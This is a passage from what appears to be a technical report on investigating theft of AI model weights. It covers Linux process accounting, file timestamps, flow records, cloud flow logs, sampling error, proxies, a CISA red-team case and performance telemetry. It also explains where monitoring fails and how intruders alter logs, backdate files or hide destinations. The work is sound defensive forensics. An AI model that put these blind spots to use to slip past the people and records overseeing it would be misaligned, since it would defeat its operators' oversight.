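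### Which programs ran

*Process accounting* is the most direct record of programs that have finished. When an administrator turns it on, the kernel adds a short entry to a file each time a process ends. The entry includes the program's name, the user, the start time and how long the process ran, but not the command's options or the bytes it sent.

In the example, a program that started at 22:04 and ran for about 8,000 seconds would match the transfer closely. Its recorded name could be misleading, because the intruder chose the file's name and the kernel records only about the first 15 characters of it. A process that is still running has no entry yet.

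A server may have process accounting because it runs atop. According to Debian, atop tries to turn accounting on if nothing else has, so that it can include processes that ended between samples. Its history is therefore useful for finding a command that ran for only a few seconds. An empty accounting file doesn't show that someone erased it, because atop may empty its own file once it passes 200 MiB, and it turns accounting off when the last copy of atop stops.

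systemd also writes a message when a service starts or stops. An intruder who clears the journal removes the old messages, but systemd still knows when each running service last started. If the logging service has been running only since 01:02 on Tuesday while the server has been up for 40 days, someone or something restarted it. A software update could be the cause, so the examiner should check the package manager's history.

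### File times and deleted files

A Linux file system keeps an *inode* for each file, which holds its size, owner, location on the disk and several timestamps. These show when someone last read the file, last changed its content and last changed the inode itself. Many file systems also store the creation time.

Linux doesn't always update a file's last-read time, so that time may not reveal a theft in which the file was only read. Because writing to the disk at every read would slow the machine, the usual setting, *relatime*, updates the time on a read only if the file has changed since the last recorded read or that recorded read is more than 24 hours old.

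| Last recorded read of the weights | After the theft at 22:04 on Monday |
|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | Still Monday 09:00 |
| Saturday 09:00 | Monday 22:04 |

In the second case, another read more than a day later will replace Monday's access time. Some administrators turn off access-time updates entirely. An unchanged time is therefore weak evidence that nobody read the file. A time that matches the network traffic is useful evidence that the file was read then, but it doesn't show who read it or how much they read.

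A file's inode change time (ctime) helps detect backdating because the ordinary commands for setting a file's timestamps can't set it, and using them updates it. If a log's modification time is 3 November but its ctime is 01:01 on the night of a later theft, the log may have been backdated. Changing a file's owner or name can also update the ctime, so the mismatch alone doesn't prove backdating.

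Like NTFS, the common Linux file systems keep a journal to recover after a crash. On ext4, this journal normally contains copies of recently changed inodes and folder contents, but not file data. When someone deletes a file, ext4 clears the file's size and location from its inode. An older copy of the inode in the journal may still have both, which could show that a terabyte archive existed and where its data was. The journal has a fixed size, though, and a busy server can overwrite it within hours.

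Linux also lets a program keep using a file after someone deletes it. The file's name disappears, but its content stays until the last program closes it. If an intruder deletes a log that the logging service still has open, an investigator can copy the whole log through the running process, including any entries written since the deletion. The same method can recover a deleted program that is still running. It doesn't work if the intruder emptied the log instead of deleting it, or once the process has stopped.

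### Restarts, containers and short-lived machines

Restarting a server can destroy some of the best evidence on it. Since version 13, Debian has kept /tmp, the folder for temporary files, in memory by default, so any tool or script that an intruder left there disappears at the next restart. New installations also delete files in /tmp that nobody has used for 10 days, and files in /var/tmp, which is still on disk, after 30 days.

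On upgraded machines, files that were in /tmp before the change stay on the disk, hidden under the new folder, and an examiner can find them by reading the disk directly.

*Containers* are isolated groups of programs that share a server's kernel but have their own view of its files and network. AI companies often run models in them. Removing a container normally deletes the files written inside it, but the server's own records can still help because the container's external traffic usually passes through the server's network interface. atop can also filter processes by container, which may help link a saved process to a container that no longer exists.

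Many companies add cloud servers when demand rises and delete them when it falls, so a server used for a theft at night may be gone by morning even if the intruder does nothing.

| Event | What investigators usually lose | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| The server restarts | Kernel counters, running processes, deleted files that were still open | Saved sysstat and atop data, login records, file times |
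| Someone removes a container | Its own files and network counters | The server's counters and performance history |
| Someone deletes a cloud machine | Its memory and usually its disk | Snapshots, backups and the provider's records |

### What a memory image preserves

A *memory image* is a copy of everything in the computer's working memory at one time. It can preserve much of what a restart would destroy: running programs and their command lines, open network connections with their remote addresses, open files, the kernel's byte counters, and commands that the user's shell has not yet saved to disk. If investigators make the image while the transfer is still running, it could show which program is sending the weights file and where the file is going.

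A week later, the sending program has finished. Fragments of its data may remain in memory, but a busy server keeps reusing that space, so an examiner can't count on finding them. The counters and any deleted log that is still open should be available.

Servers that run large models can have a terabyte or more of memory, which is slow to copy. At 1 GB per second, an image of 2 TB takes about 33 minutes, and programs keep changing the memory in the meantime. The first part of the image may refer to processes that no longer exist in the last part. If the server is a virtual machine, the hypervisor can avoid this by pausing the machine while it takes a snapshot. An ordinary memory image also leaves out the graphics processors' separate memory, which usually holds a running model's weights.

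Linux Magazine's *Footprints* notes that investigators normally examine an exact copy of a compromised system offline, and that many make several copies so they can study the problem in different ways while preserving the original. On a Linux server, they should save the memory and the kernel's counters before shutting it down to copy the disk.

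## Network flow and gateway records kept on other devices

An intruder with root access can alter nearly every record on a Linux server, but the stolen data still has to pass through other devices to leave the organisation. The router that forwards the data may record its volume, and a firewall or web gateway may log the connection. Clearing the server's logs does not affect these records. They can include the destination address, which SRUM and the Linux byte counters lack, but they seldom show which file was sent or which program sent it.

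### How a router makes a flow record

Computers send data over a network in packets. Each packet begins with a header that contains the addresses of the sender and receiver and, usually, two port numbers, which identify the program or service on each computer. Storing every packet would take a lot of space, so many routers keep only a summary.

*Cisco Systems NetFlow Services Export Version 9* (Claise, 2004) defines a flow as a one-way sequence of packets that pass through a network device and share some properties. NetFlow is Cisco's system for recording flows and the basis for IPFIX, a later open standard.

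*Flow Monitoring Explained* describes how a router reads each packet's addresses, port numbers and protocol, and looks for that combination in a table in its memory. The router adds the packet and its bytes to the matching entry's counts, or starts a new entry if there is no match. An upload normally produces two entries, one for the data going out and a much smaller one for the acknowledgements coming back.

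The router later sends the entry as a flow record to a *collector*, a separate server that stores the records. Claise gives four conditions for sending one:

- the connection ends
- no packet arrives for a set period
- a timer for long-running flows runs out
- the router runs short of memory, or a counter reaches its limit

The timer for long flows determines how many records a long transfer of stolen data produces. In an example from Velan and Jirsik's *On the Impact of Flow Monitoring Configuration* (2020), a ten-minute connection becomes ten records with a one-minute timer but two with a five-minute timer. Typical settings range from two to 30 minutes, according to *Flow Monitoring Explained*. According to Extreme Networks' *Configuring the Active Flow Export Timer*, the default is 30 minutes, and the analysis software has to recognise the separate records as one flow.

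In the one-terabyte example, a 30-minute timer would produce four records of 225 GB and one of 100 GB. A one-minute timer would produce 133 records of 7.5 GB and one of 2.5 GB. An investigator who looks only for a single one-terabyte record would miss the copy in both cases, and should instead add up all records between the same two addresses.

Counter limits can also split a flow into several records. A 32-bit byte counter holds at most about 4.3 GB, which the example reaches in 34 seconds. A router with such counters should send a record before reaching the limit. If it doesn't, the count restarts from zero and the total comes out far too low.

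Flow records are small. The nine fields that *Flow Monitoring Explained* lists as a common minimum need about 45 bytes, so 134 records describing a terabyte transfer would fit in about 6 KB. Pochan (2016), in the Carnegie Mellon University presentation *Netflow in Daily Information Security Operations*, estimates that 3 TB of storage can hold up to a year of flow data. Records kept that long could still cover a theft that an organisation discovers months later.

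### Missing records

Most routers send flow records over UDP, which doesn't resend lost packets. *Flow Monitoring Explained* warns that heavy traffic can cause significant losses. In the example, losing one 30-minute record would remove 225 GB from the total, while losing a one-minute record would remove only 7.5 GB.

An examiner can check for lost flow records because NetFlow version 9 numbers the packets that carry them. If the collector stored the numbers, a gap between 8,114 and 8,116 means that one packet of records is missing. The gap doesn't show whether someone interfered with the records or the network was busy. A router can also send its records to several collectors, and one collector may have records that another missed.

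A separate device called a *flow probe* can make the records in the router's place. It receives a copy of the traffic from a tap on the cable or from a mirror port on a network switch. *Flow Monitoring Explained* describes taps as generally preferable, because mirroring can delay, reorder or lose packets. A mirror port needs twice the speed of the link it copies, because it carries the traffic from both directions. If a theft fills a 1 Gb/s link, the outgoing data and the returning acknowledgements together exceed what a 1 Gb/s mirror port can carry.

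### Types of network record

| Record | What it usually contains | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Full flow record | Addresses, ports, times, packets and bytes | Content, program and user |
| Sampled flow record | The same fields, with estimated counts | Short connections |
| Cloud flow log | Similar fields, sometimes with the virtual machine or cloud service | Traffic that the provider excludes |
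| Firewall log | Allowed and blocked connections, and changes of address | Content, and sometimes the amount sent |
| Web proxy log | The website, the computer that requested it and sometimes the user | Traffic that doesn't go through the proxy |
| Packet capture | The packets themselves | The meaning of encrypted content |

### How much sampling matters

Busy routers often examine only one packet in N and multiply the counts by N. Cloudflare's *Recommended sampling rate* suggests sampling 1 in 100 to 1 in 500 packets for low traffic, and 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 4,000 for high traffic.

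The error depends on how many packets the router samples. Suppose it samples each packet with the same small probability and ends up with *c* packets from a transfer. Repeated samples of the same transfer would vary, with a standard deviation of about √c. About 95% of results fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the true value, so:

95% relative error ≈ 1.96 × √c ÷ c = 1.96 ÷ √c

For 1,500-byte packets and a rate of 1 in 1,000, this gives:

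| Amount sent | Packets | Sampled packets | 95% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MB | 6,667 | about 7 | about 76% |
| 1 GB | 667,000 | about 667 | 7.6% |
| 1 TB | 667 million | about 667,000 | 0.24% |

Even when a device samples only 1 in 4,000 packets, the error in estimating a one-terabyte transfer is only about 0.5%. Sampling therefore does little to obscure whether a terabyte left the network, and losing a single flow record can matter far more.

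The short formula slightly overestimates the error. In *Packet Sampling Basics*, Phaal and Panchen take 2,500 samples from a million packets and find that 1,000 carry voice calls, so the best estimate is 400,000 voice packets. Their full formula gives an error of 4.8%, while the short one gives about 6%. The two differ because voice makes up a large share of the samples, and the difference disappears when the traffic being measured is a small share.

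These figures are for packet counts. The error for bytes is larger by a factor of √(1 + CV²), where CV is the standard deviation of packet size divided by the average, according to Google's guide *VPC Flow Logs* (Sachs and Raz, 2025). In a bulk upload, nearly all packets are the same size, so the factor is close to 1. If the standard deviation equals the average, the error is about 41% larger.

Sampling is much worse at capturing the intruder's other activity. At a rate of 1 in 1,000 packets, a remote login of 200 packets has an 82% chance of leaving no trace. The investigator may have good evidence that the terabyte left the network but none of the short connection the intruder used to start the copy.

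### Cloud flow logs

Cloud providers offer similar records for the virtual networks they run for customers. The provider generates these records outside the virtual machine, so root access to the machine isn't enough to edit them. A customer normally has to turn them on, and someone with sufficient rights in the customer's cloud account can turn them off.

If the copy uses a single connection and starts at the beginning of an interval, the default settings would produce roughly these records:

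| Provider | Interval | Records with byte counts | Data in each full interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | Up to 10 minutes | 14 | 75 GB |
| Microsoft Azure | 5 minutes | 27 | 37.5 GB |
| Google Cloud | 5 seconds | 1,600, before Google discards any | 625 MB |

According to AWS's *Flow log records*, the interval is never more than a minute on machines that use AWS's Nitro hardware. AWS usually delivers the records within five or ten minutes, depending on where the customer stores them. They may arrive later, so an investigator following a transfer in progress shouldn't treat the latest few minutes as complete.

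AWS can also skip flow log records because of an internal error or lack of capacity, according to its *Flow log limitations*, and it marks these gaps in a status field. The logs leave out some traffic, including requests to Amazon's own DNS server, which translates website names into addresses. Intruders can hide data in such requests, but sending a terabyte at 150 bytes per request would take about 6.7 billion requests.

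Google Cloud's *VPC Flow Logs* describes two rounds of sampling. Google first samples packets at a rate that depends on how busy the physical computer is, and the customer can't change this rate. Google then keeps a proportion of the resulting log entries, by default either half or all of them, depending on how the customer set up the logs. It stores the entries for 30 days by default.

The first round of sampling has little effect on the accuracy of the packet count for a large theft. Sachs and Raz estimate that on a very busy computer, at the 99.9th percentile for sampling, the count is only 46% accurate for 10,000 packets but 99% accurate for 100 million. A terabyte has more than 600 million packets.

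The second round may matter more than Sachs and Raz's method suggests. They treat keeping half the entries as equivalent to halving the number of sampled packets. This works well when the traffic is spread over many connections, but each entry for one huge upload contains a large part of the total. If Google chooses the entries independently, keeping half of 1,600 would add an error of about 5%. At the longest interval, 15 minutes, there would be only nine entries and an error of about 65%. An investigator should therefore know both settings before relying on a total from Google's logs.

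Microsoft's *Virtual network flow logs* explains that Azure puts bytes sent and bytes received in the same record. If a customer changes the access keys of the storage account that holds the logs, logging stops until someone disables and re-enables it. Routine security maintenance can therefore cause a gap in the logs.

Some Azure customers still have network security group flow logs, an older type of log. According to Microsoft's *Flow logging for network security groups*, nobody has been able to create new ones since 30 June 2025, and Microsoft will retire the feature on 30 September 2027. Records already in storage will remain until the customer's retention period ends.

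### From an address to a computer and a user

Many organisations use *network address translation*, which lets many computers share one public address. As a packet leaves, the firewall replaces the computer's internal address with the shared one. A flow record made outside the firewall therefore doesn't identify the computer that sent the data.

Pochan shows how to trace such a connection. An alarm reported 1,762,634 packets in one day from a shared address to an unknown server, over SSH. The firewall's log recorded the internal address it had translated and the port number it had used. Windows security logs in a central system then linked the internal address to a user, st_smith. Investigators asked the user about the traffic and learned that it was going to the user's private website.

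The last step worked here because a central system held the sign-in records. It would be harder if they were only in the Windows log on the computer itself, which an intruder may have cleared. The times also have to match closely, because a firewall reuses port numbers and an office network may give the same internal address to another computer the next day.

In AWS VPC flow logs, the pkt-srcaddr field can preserve the original source address when traffic passes through a NAT gateway. The default log format omits this field, and customers can't change the format of an existing flow log. If nobody included the field before the incident, the investigator will need flow logs from the sending machine's network interface.

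The destination can be just as uncertain. In Pochan's case, a search for the name behind the external address led only to Akamai, a company that delivers websites for many customers. AWS's logs can identify the destination as S3, Amazon's storage service, but have no field for the bucket, the customer's named storage area. A terabyte sent to the organisation's own bucket therefore looks the same in these logs as one sent to an intruder's.

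Tunnels also hide the destination. A VPN wraps each packet inside another addressed to the VPN server, so a router along the route records only that server as the destination. Flow records made where the traffic leaves the tunnel may give the final address, but an outside company or the intruder may control that point.

Data can also leave by a route that nobody monitors. A router can't count what an employee sends through a phone's mobile connection or carries out on an external disk. Large organisations may have several internet links, and an investigator with records from only one can't rule out a transfer over another.

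### Web proxies and the failure at Equifax

A *web proxy* fetches websites on behalf of an organisation's computers. Every request then reaches the outer router from the proxy's address, so investigators need the proxy's log to identify the computer that made it. The log may also contain the full web address and the name of an uploaded file.

Encryption hides those details unless the proxy or another gateway decrypts the traffic. Such a gateway usually inspects the decrypted content and encrypts it again before passing it on. This can give an investigator direct evidence of which data left the network, but someone has to keep the gateway's certificates and keys up to date.

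In July 2017, administrators at Equifax, a US credit-reporting company, discovered that attackers had reached the documents in an online portal for consumer disputes, according to *Data Protection* (2018), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). Equifax had a device to inspect network traffic, but a digital certificate had expired about 10 months before the breach. Encrypted traffic went uninspected throughout that period, according to a GAO passage quoted by the security blog Shostack + Friends.

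According to a congressional report quoted on Stack Exchange, the certificate expired on 31 January 2016 and Equifax had no visibility into this traffic for nineteen months, a longer gap than in the other account. Both accounts attribute the failure to the certificate. The report adds that the device's default setting let traffic continue after the certificate expired, so users would not have noticed anything stop working.

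As with SRUM, an empty alert log proves little unless other entries, such as those for ordinary encrypted connections, show that the device was working that night. Flow records don't depend on decryption, so if a router near the inspection device kept them, they could still show how much data passed through and where it went.

### Packet capture

A packet capture contains the most detail but needs a lot of storage. A 1 Gb/s link in constant use carries 10.8 TB a day in each direction, so 100 TB of storage would hold about nine days of outgoing traffic. Organisations can save space by keeping only the first 100 bytes of each packet, which would shrink 1 TB of 1,500-byte packets to about 67 GB. The shortened packets preserve the addresses and timing but lose almost all of the content.

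If an intruder sent the weights over an encrypted connection, even a full packet capture contains only a terabyte of apparently random data, which an investigator can't identify as the model without the key. But the start of an encrypted web connection often reveals the website's name, which may be more informative than an IP address that several websites share.

### Telling a theft from normal traffic

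Most office computers receive more data from the internet than they send. In one connection from Microsoft's sample log, a virtual machine sent 2,217 bytes and received 32,466, a sent-to-received ratio of about 0.07. Uploading stolen data reverses this pattern. If the receiving computer acknowledges every second packet with a 52-byte reply, a terabyte upload brings back about 17 GB, for a ratio of about 58. Many modern systems acknowledge less often, which would make the ratio higher.

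The ratio of data sent to data received should count only traffic with outside addresses. If an intruder copies a terabyte of weights from an internal server to a workstation and then sends them out of the network, the workstation has received and sent the same amount, so its overall ratio is close to 1. Web servers and backup systems normally send much more than they receive, so their own past ratios are a better guide.

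Cisco's *Telemetry-Based Infrastructure Device Integrity Monitoring* recommends looking for sudden increases in traffic to particular destinations, especially new ones. It also advises recording a baseline of normal traffic before anyone could have compromised the network. Otherwise the baseline may include the intruder's traffic.

Pochan's SSH alarm shows that unusual traffic can easily be innocent. Even if all 1,762,634 packets were full size, they carried only about 2.6 GB, less than 0.3% of a terabyte. Another of Pochan's rules checked for computers that contact the same outside address at regular intervals, as malware often does. It flagged a connection to the website of Fedora, a version of Linux, and Pochan remarks that "everything beacons". The presentation doesn't include the number of false alarms.

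False alarms are a greater burden for daily monitoring than for an investigation. If a rule wrongly flags one computer in 1,000 each day, an organisation with 5,000 computers gets five false alarms a day. An investigator who already suspects one server and one night has far fewer results to check, so can use a more sensitive rule.

### What a US red team left in the records

In 2023, a *red team* from the US cybersecurity agency CISA broke into a large federal organisation's network to test its defences. A red team imitates real attackers with permission. CISA (2024) reports that the team worked undetected for about five months, then spent three months helping the defenders reconstruct what it had done.

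A fault in the team's control software sent 8 GB of continuous traffic in one afternoon, and the organisation's tools didn't classify it as unusual. A router sampling 1 in 1,000 packets would still have recorded about 5,300 full-size packets, enough to estimate the total within 3%. A record can therefore hold clear evidence of a transfer that nobody noticed at the time.

The organisation understood the full extent of the intrusion only after analysing records from hosts, the internal network, outside connections and user authentication. Records of outside connections can reveal the address an intruder's software connects to, and internal network records may show which other computers it reached. Authentication records can identify the accounts involved, and the hosts may still contain the software.

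CISA wanted the defenders to be able to investigate everything, so the red team didn't delete logs. The exercise therefore shows how scattered the evidence of an intrusion can be even when nobody tampers with it, but it doesn't test how much evidence survives tampering.

Several ordinary weaknesses made the reconstruction harder:

- The organisation kept logs for only 60 to 90 days. If this applied to its network records, it had already lost those from the first two months or so when CISA told its security staff about the exercise.
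- Address translation between different parts of the internal network made connections difficult to follow.
- The defenders didn't monitor DNS traffic because they believed their parent organisation was doing so.
- Some important data was in long-term storage, where nobody had analysed it.

The red team also disguised some destinations. It sent traffic to public websites it didn't own and included an instruction for the company delivering those websites to forward the traffic to the team. A flow record would contain only the delivery company's address. CISA recommends that organisations define which outside connections each system needs and investigate the rest, because a list of known bad addresses misses this kind of traffic.

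When the defenders captured packets, they did so on computers that the red team controlled, so the team could watch the capture and could have altered the files. A tap on the cable would have avoided this problem. Analysts also misjudged when the intrusion began because they trusted file timestamps that the team had changed. Flow records from a router could have helped correct that error.

### When the router itself is compromised

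An intruder who controls the router has the same power over its records as the network administrator. Cisco warns that a compromised device may produce flow records that leave out the intruder's control traffic. The device could leave out a terabyte of other traffic in the same way. The router's interface counters, which monitoring systems often read for capacity planning, are also doubtful because they come from the same device.

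Cisco recommends collecting traffic data on both sides of a suspect device. Suppose a switch inside the network and a probe outside the router each make their own flow records:

| Inside switch | Router's own records | Outside probe | What may have happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB | 1 TB | 1 TB | The router forwarded the data and recorded it normally |
| 1 TB | Nothing | 1 TB | Someone altered the router's records, or the records were lost |
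| Nothing | Nothing | 1 TB | The router sent the data itself, or the data reached it by another route |

The last two rows can have innocent explanations. Traffic sometimes enters a network through one router and leaves through another, and some normal traffic, such as a broadcast to many receivers, appears to leave a router without having entered it. Address translation also changes the addresses between the two measurements, so an investigator may have to match the flows by time and size. A steady flow of 125 MB per second for 2 hours 13 minutes is distinctive enough to match this way on most office links.

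The outside measurement should come from equipment with different administrators and passwords. The internet carrier's own flow records or billing totals meet that condition.

The collector needs the same separation. In CISA's exercise, the organisation kept its defensive systems in a separate Windows domain, a group of computers with its own administrators. The red team still found a likely way in through an identity management server it had already compromised.

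When the intruder gained control of the router also matters. In the one-terabyte example, a router with a one-minute timer sends its last record of the copy soon after 00:13. If the intruder takes over the router at 01:00, they can stop or falsify later records, but the records of the copy are already on the collector. If they controlled the router before 22:00, it may never have sent those records.

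## Performance monitoring as evidence of bulk reading

Routers and switches count every byte that crosses each of their ports, even if they don't make flow records. Many organisations collect these counts on a monitoring server, with similar ones from hosts and storage systems, to find faults and plan capacity. This *performance telemetry* can show that a host read a terabyte of weights from storage, while records made at the edge of the network can't. Someone who controls only a Linux server can alter the sysstat files on it, but not the telemetry on the monitoring server. But companies that run AI models routinely read their own weights in full, so a large read isn't suspicious by itself.

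### How a monitoring server builds a history

A network device keeps a running total of the bytes sent and received on each interface. The monitoring server asks for that total at regular intervals, or *polls* the device, usually through the Simple Network Management Protocol (SNMP). A typical interval is five minutes, according to Roughan, in *A Case-study of the Accuracy of SNMP Measurements*. The server then calculates:

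average rate = (new total − previous total) ÷ seconds between the two polls

If a device's total of bytes sent rises from 6,200 GB at 22:00 to 6,237.5 GB at 22:05, its average rate was 125 MB per second. If the 22:05 poll is missed, the total at 22:10 still includes everything sent since 22:00, but the rate can only be averaged over the full ten minutes. A restart usually resets the total to zero, and anything counted after the last poll is lost.

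On hosts, a small program called an agent reports processor, memory, disk and network activity in much the same way. According to the documentation for Prometheus, an open-source monitoring system, each stored measurement takes about one to two bytes. If 1,000 hosts each report 1,000 measurements every 15 seconds, they would produce up to 11.5 GB a day, or 346 GB in 30 days. Polling every five minutes would need a twentieth of the space.

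Administrators therefore have to choose between detailed readings and a long history. RRDtool, the software that collected Roughan's data, keeps recent readings in full and replaces older ones with averages over longer periods. It might keep five-minute readings for two days and hourly averages for two months. Other systems delete old data. Virtuozzo's *Configuring retention policy for Prometheus metrics* gives a default retention period of seven days for the company's cluster software, so an investigator who hears of a theft on the eighth day could find no readings from the time it happened.

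### Counters that rise during a bulk read

Reading a large file raises several counters at once. *Tracking System Behavior from Resource Usage Data* (Sorkunlu, Chandola and Patra, 2017) analyses supercomputer measurements, including disk sectors read, bytes read through Lustre (a file system that many computers share over a network) and bytes carried by Lustre's network connection. Some systems also count *cache misses*, which occur when requested data isn't in fast memory and has to come from disk.

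| Counter | Increase from reading 1 TB | When it may not rise |
|---|---|---|
| Disk sectors read | About 1.95 billion sectors of 512 bytes | The file is already in memory |
| Bytes read through a shared file system | 1 TB | The weights are on the host's own disk |
| Bytes received on the network interface | Slightly more than 1 TB | The weights are on the host's own disk or already in its memory |
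| Cache misses | Up to 244 million, if counted in 4,096-byte pages | Another program read the file recently |

These counters don't normally include file names. A storage system that counts separately for each client or volume is much more useful than one that keeps a single total, especially if the weights have their own volume.

### The one-terabyte example at three resolutions

At 1 Gb/s, 1,000 GB would appear in 15-second readings as 533 intervals of 1.875 GB and a last one of 0.625 GB. Five-minute readings would show 26 intervals of 37.5 GB and a last one of 25 GB, and hourly readings would match SRUM's hourly rows.

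Averaging has a greater effect on faster copies. A host might read from a nearby storage system at 100 Gb/s, which would take only 80 seconds. The table gives the highest average rate and the number of readings affected, if the copy starts exactly on the hour and there is no other traffic:

| Interval | At 1 Gb/s | At 10 Gb/s | At 100 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 125 MB/s, 534 readings | 1,250 MB/s, 54 readings | 12,500 MB/s, 6 readings |
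| 5 minutes | 125 MB/s, 27 readings | 1,250 MB/s, 3 readings | 3,333 MB/s, 1 reading |
| 1 hour | 125 MB/s, 3 readings | 278 MB/s, 1 reading | 278 MB/s, 1 reading |

In the hourly data, the two faster copies look identical, so an examiner can no longer tell whether the read took 80 seconds or 13 minutes. The examiner can still calculate the total amount read, because an average of 278 MB/s over 3,600 seconds is 1,000 GB.

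Even when averaging preserves the total volume of data read, a bulk read can be hard to distinguish from other traffic. A terabyte averaged over a whole day adds only 11.6 MB/s. On a storage connection that normally carries 500 MB/s, this is an increase of about 2%, well within ordinary daily variation. An investigator should therefore export the detailed readings before the monitoring server replaces them with averages.

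### How accurate are polled counters?

Roughan tested them on Abilene, a US research network, using data from 23,498 five-minute intervals between 4 January and 28 March 2006. Each of the network's 14 links had an interface at both ends. Almost every byte that enters one end of a link should leave the other within the same interval, so Roughan compared the two counts and treated any difference as measurement error.

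The typical error was about 0.5% of the link's average traffic, and roughly 90% of errors were below 1%. A few were as large as the traffic itself. Less than 0.8% of the data was missing on any link.

The small errors came mostly from timing. If the monitoring server polls a device two seconds late, it counts two seconds of traffic in the wrong interval, and the next interval is short by the same amount. These errors cancel when an examiner adds the intervals together, except at the beginning and end. Roughan estimated that the timing was usually off by less than three seconds. In the one-terabyte example, a three-second error at each end would change the total by at most 750 MB, or 0.075%.

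Large errors don't cancel in this way. They tended to occur near gaps in the data, and Roughan thought the most likely cause was the monitoring system losing track of a counter when it restarted. Such an error can look like a sudden burst of traffic. A copy at 1 Gb/s would affect 27 consecutive five-minute readings, which would be hard to mistake for a single bad reading, but a copy that appears in only one reading needs confirmation from another device.

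Gaps in the readings can occur without tampering. Abilene's slowest link was missing 173 readings in one direction and 178 in the other, while no other link was missing more than eight. Roughan suggested that the device had delayed answering polls while the link was busy, or that congestion had caused polls to be lost. A large theft of data could also cause such a gap, so a gap on the night of a theft doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the monitoring.

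Old 32-bit counters can produce a far worse error because they restart from zero after 4.3 GB. At 1 Gb/s, such a counter would restart eight times between five-minute polls, and the server would record 3.14 GB instead of 37.5 GB. The terabyte would appear as about 85 GB. An examiner should check which counters the server polled before concluding that a transfer was too small to matter.

Roughan doesn't claim that Abilene's error rates apply elsewhere, and the method can't detect an error that affects both ends of a link equally. But any organisation that polls both ends of its links can repeat the test on its own data.

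### Comparing the host with the switch

The same test can expose a host that reports false figures. A host's network interface and its switch port are connected by a single cable, so their counts should nearly match. If the host reports sending 40 GB on Monday night and the switch counted 1.04 TB, timing errors can't explain the difference.

An intruder with administrator rights on the host can falsify what its monitoring agent reports, but can't change the switch's count of the data the host sent, the storage system's count of the data it supplied, or figures the monitoring server had already stored. If the host stops reporting, the monitoring server's records will show a gap. However, if the weights were on the host's own disk, only the host counted the read, so the investigator has to rely on the switch's count.

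The monitoring server's administrator can delete the whole performance history. In Virtuozzo's default setup, the same server manages the cluster and stores its performance data, so an intruder who takes over that server controls both the cluster and the data.

### When reading the weights is normal

A model server loads the weights into memory each time it starts. If 20 servers run a one-terabyte model and each restarts once a day, they read 20 TB of weights daily. Copying the weights once to steal them adds 1 TB, or 5%, the same as one extra restart after a crash.

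It is more useful to compare the reads with the schedule of jobs and restarts:

unexplained bytes = bytes read − (authorised loads × bytes read per load)

Suppose the storage system counts the following reads on Monday evening:

| Host | Data read | What the schedule shows | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model server A | 1 TB | One restart | None |
| Model server B | 2 TB | One restart | 1 TB |
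| Test machine | 1 TB | No job, and no permission to load the model | 1 TB |

The test machine is the strongest lead, even though it read no more than server A. Server B may have started loading the model, failed and tried again, so the examiner should look for a crash at that time. The examiner should also account for backups and copies to other sites. Large models often run on several servers that each load only a part, and a server that still has the file in memory may read almost nothing from storage when it restarts. The organisation should therefore measure how much data a few ordinary loads read, instead of assuming that each one reads the full size of the file.

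After loading a model, a server normally begins to answer requests, and its outgoing traffic stays small compared with the size of the weights. If a host receives 1 TB from storage and then sends 1 TB to an outside address, a restart explains the read but not the outgoing transfer. If the server usually loads the model in minutes, a read that lasts more than two hours at 125 MB/s suggests that something slower, such as an internet connection, limited the speed.

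The comparison fails if the intruder's activity appears in the schedule. Someone with a stolen account could submit a job that looks legitimate, so the examiner needs to ask the account's owner whether they started it. An intruder could also copy weights that are already in a running server's memory, which would add nothing to the storage system's count.

The job schedule may be incomplete. Austin, Shilpika and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding Large-Scale HPC System Behavior Through Cluster-Based Visual Analytics* that analysts need system logs to distinguish unusual behaviour from maintenance and manual work, but that organisations don't always collect these logs alongside the monitoring data. An administrator who loads a model by hand to test it may leave no entry in the schedule.

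### What tests on computer clusters have found

Researchers have tested ways to find unusual activity in performance data, but mostly to detect faults. Sorkunlu and colleagues used 2013 data from Lonestar4, a supercomputer in Texas. They took readings every ten minutes from 1,766 of its 1,888 computers and analysed 86 of the 216 available measurements.

Their method analyses three hours of readings at a time. It summarises the data as a smaller set of patterns across computers, measurements and time, and uses these patterns to predict the latest reading. It then combines the prediction errors into one number for the whole system. Predictions improved when the researchers first sorted the computers into five groups by the jobs they were running, since computers on the same job tend to behave alike.

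In March 2013, the error exceeded the researchers' threshold four times. Each time, the system logs contained serious faults, such as unreachable computers or failures in the shared file system. Sorkunlu and colleagues don't report how many faults the method missed. The method would probably be a poor alarm for theft, because one computer reading a terabyte would have little effect on a number that covers 1,766 of them. The underlying data would be more useful to an investigator, since it includes how many bytes each computer read.

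*INSIGHT-HPC* (Kadel, Li and Chen, 2026) combined minute-by-minute measurements from 118 computers with scheduling records for 13,266 jobs over 79 days. The system first detects unusual readings, then checks whether a job explains them and whether they are physically plausible. A final model, trained on known faults, selects which alerts to show.

When a job started on one computer, its power use jumped from 690 watts to nearly 915. The statistical check flagged the jump, but the system suppressed the alert because the schedule showed that a job had started. On another computer, the researchers simulated an extra 130 watts for four hours while no job was running, and the system raised its most serious alert. The equivalent in storage data would be an unexplained terabyte read on an idle host.

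Kadel and colleagues also compared the power that computers reported with separate measurements from the equipment supplying each rack. A mismatch usually meant a faulty sensor or missing reports. Comparing a host's byte count with the switch's follows the same reasoning.

The test period covered the last 12 days and included 29 real failures and 140 simulated ones. The system caught 81.7% of the faults, and 91.3% of its alerts matched a fault. The statistical check alone caught 95.5% of the faults, but only 39.3% of its alerts were correct.

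These results depend heavily on the number of simulated faults. The published figures imply about 14 false alerts in 12 days. If the detector had only the 29 real failures to find, and its rates of detection and false alerts stayed the same, roughly 60% to 65% of its alerts would have been correct. Thefts of model weights are much rarer than hardware faults, so nearly every alert from a similar theft detector would be false.

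The system relied mainly on power, temperature and processor use, and neither study included a theft. A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could copy a model with permission at several speeds, making some of the copies during ordinary restarts, and see whether analysts who have only the telemetry and the schedule can find them.

### Intrusions that people noticed during ordinary work

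Administrators have found intruders with much simpler methods. Smith (2011), in *Health or Performance monitoring to detect security events*, relays an account from an administrator who regularly checked performance graphs. The graphs had revealed a compromised computer looking up millions of mail-server records to send spam, and a port scan that caused a spike in blocked packets.

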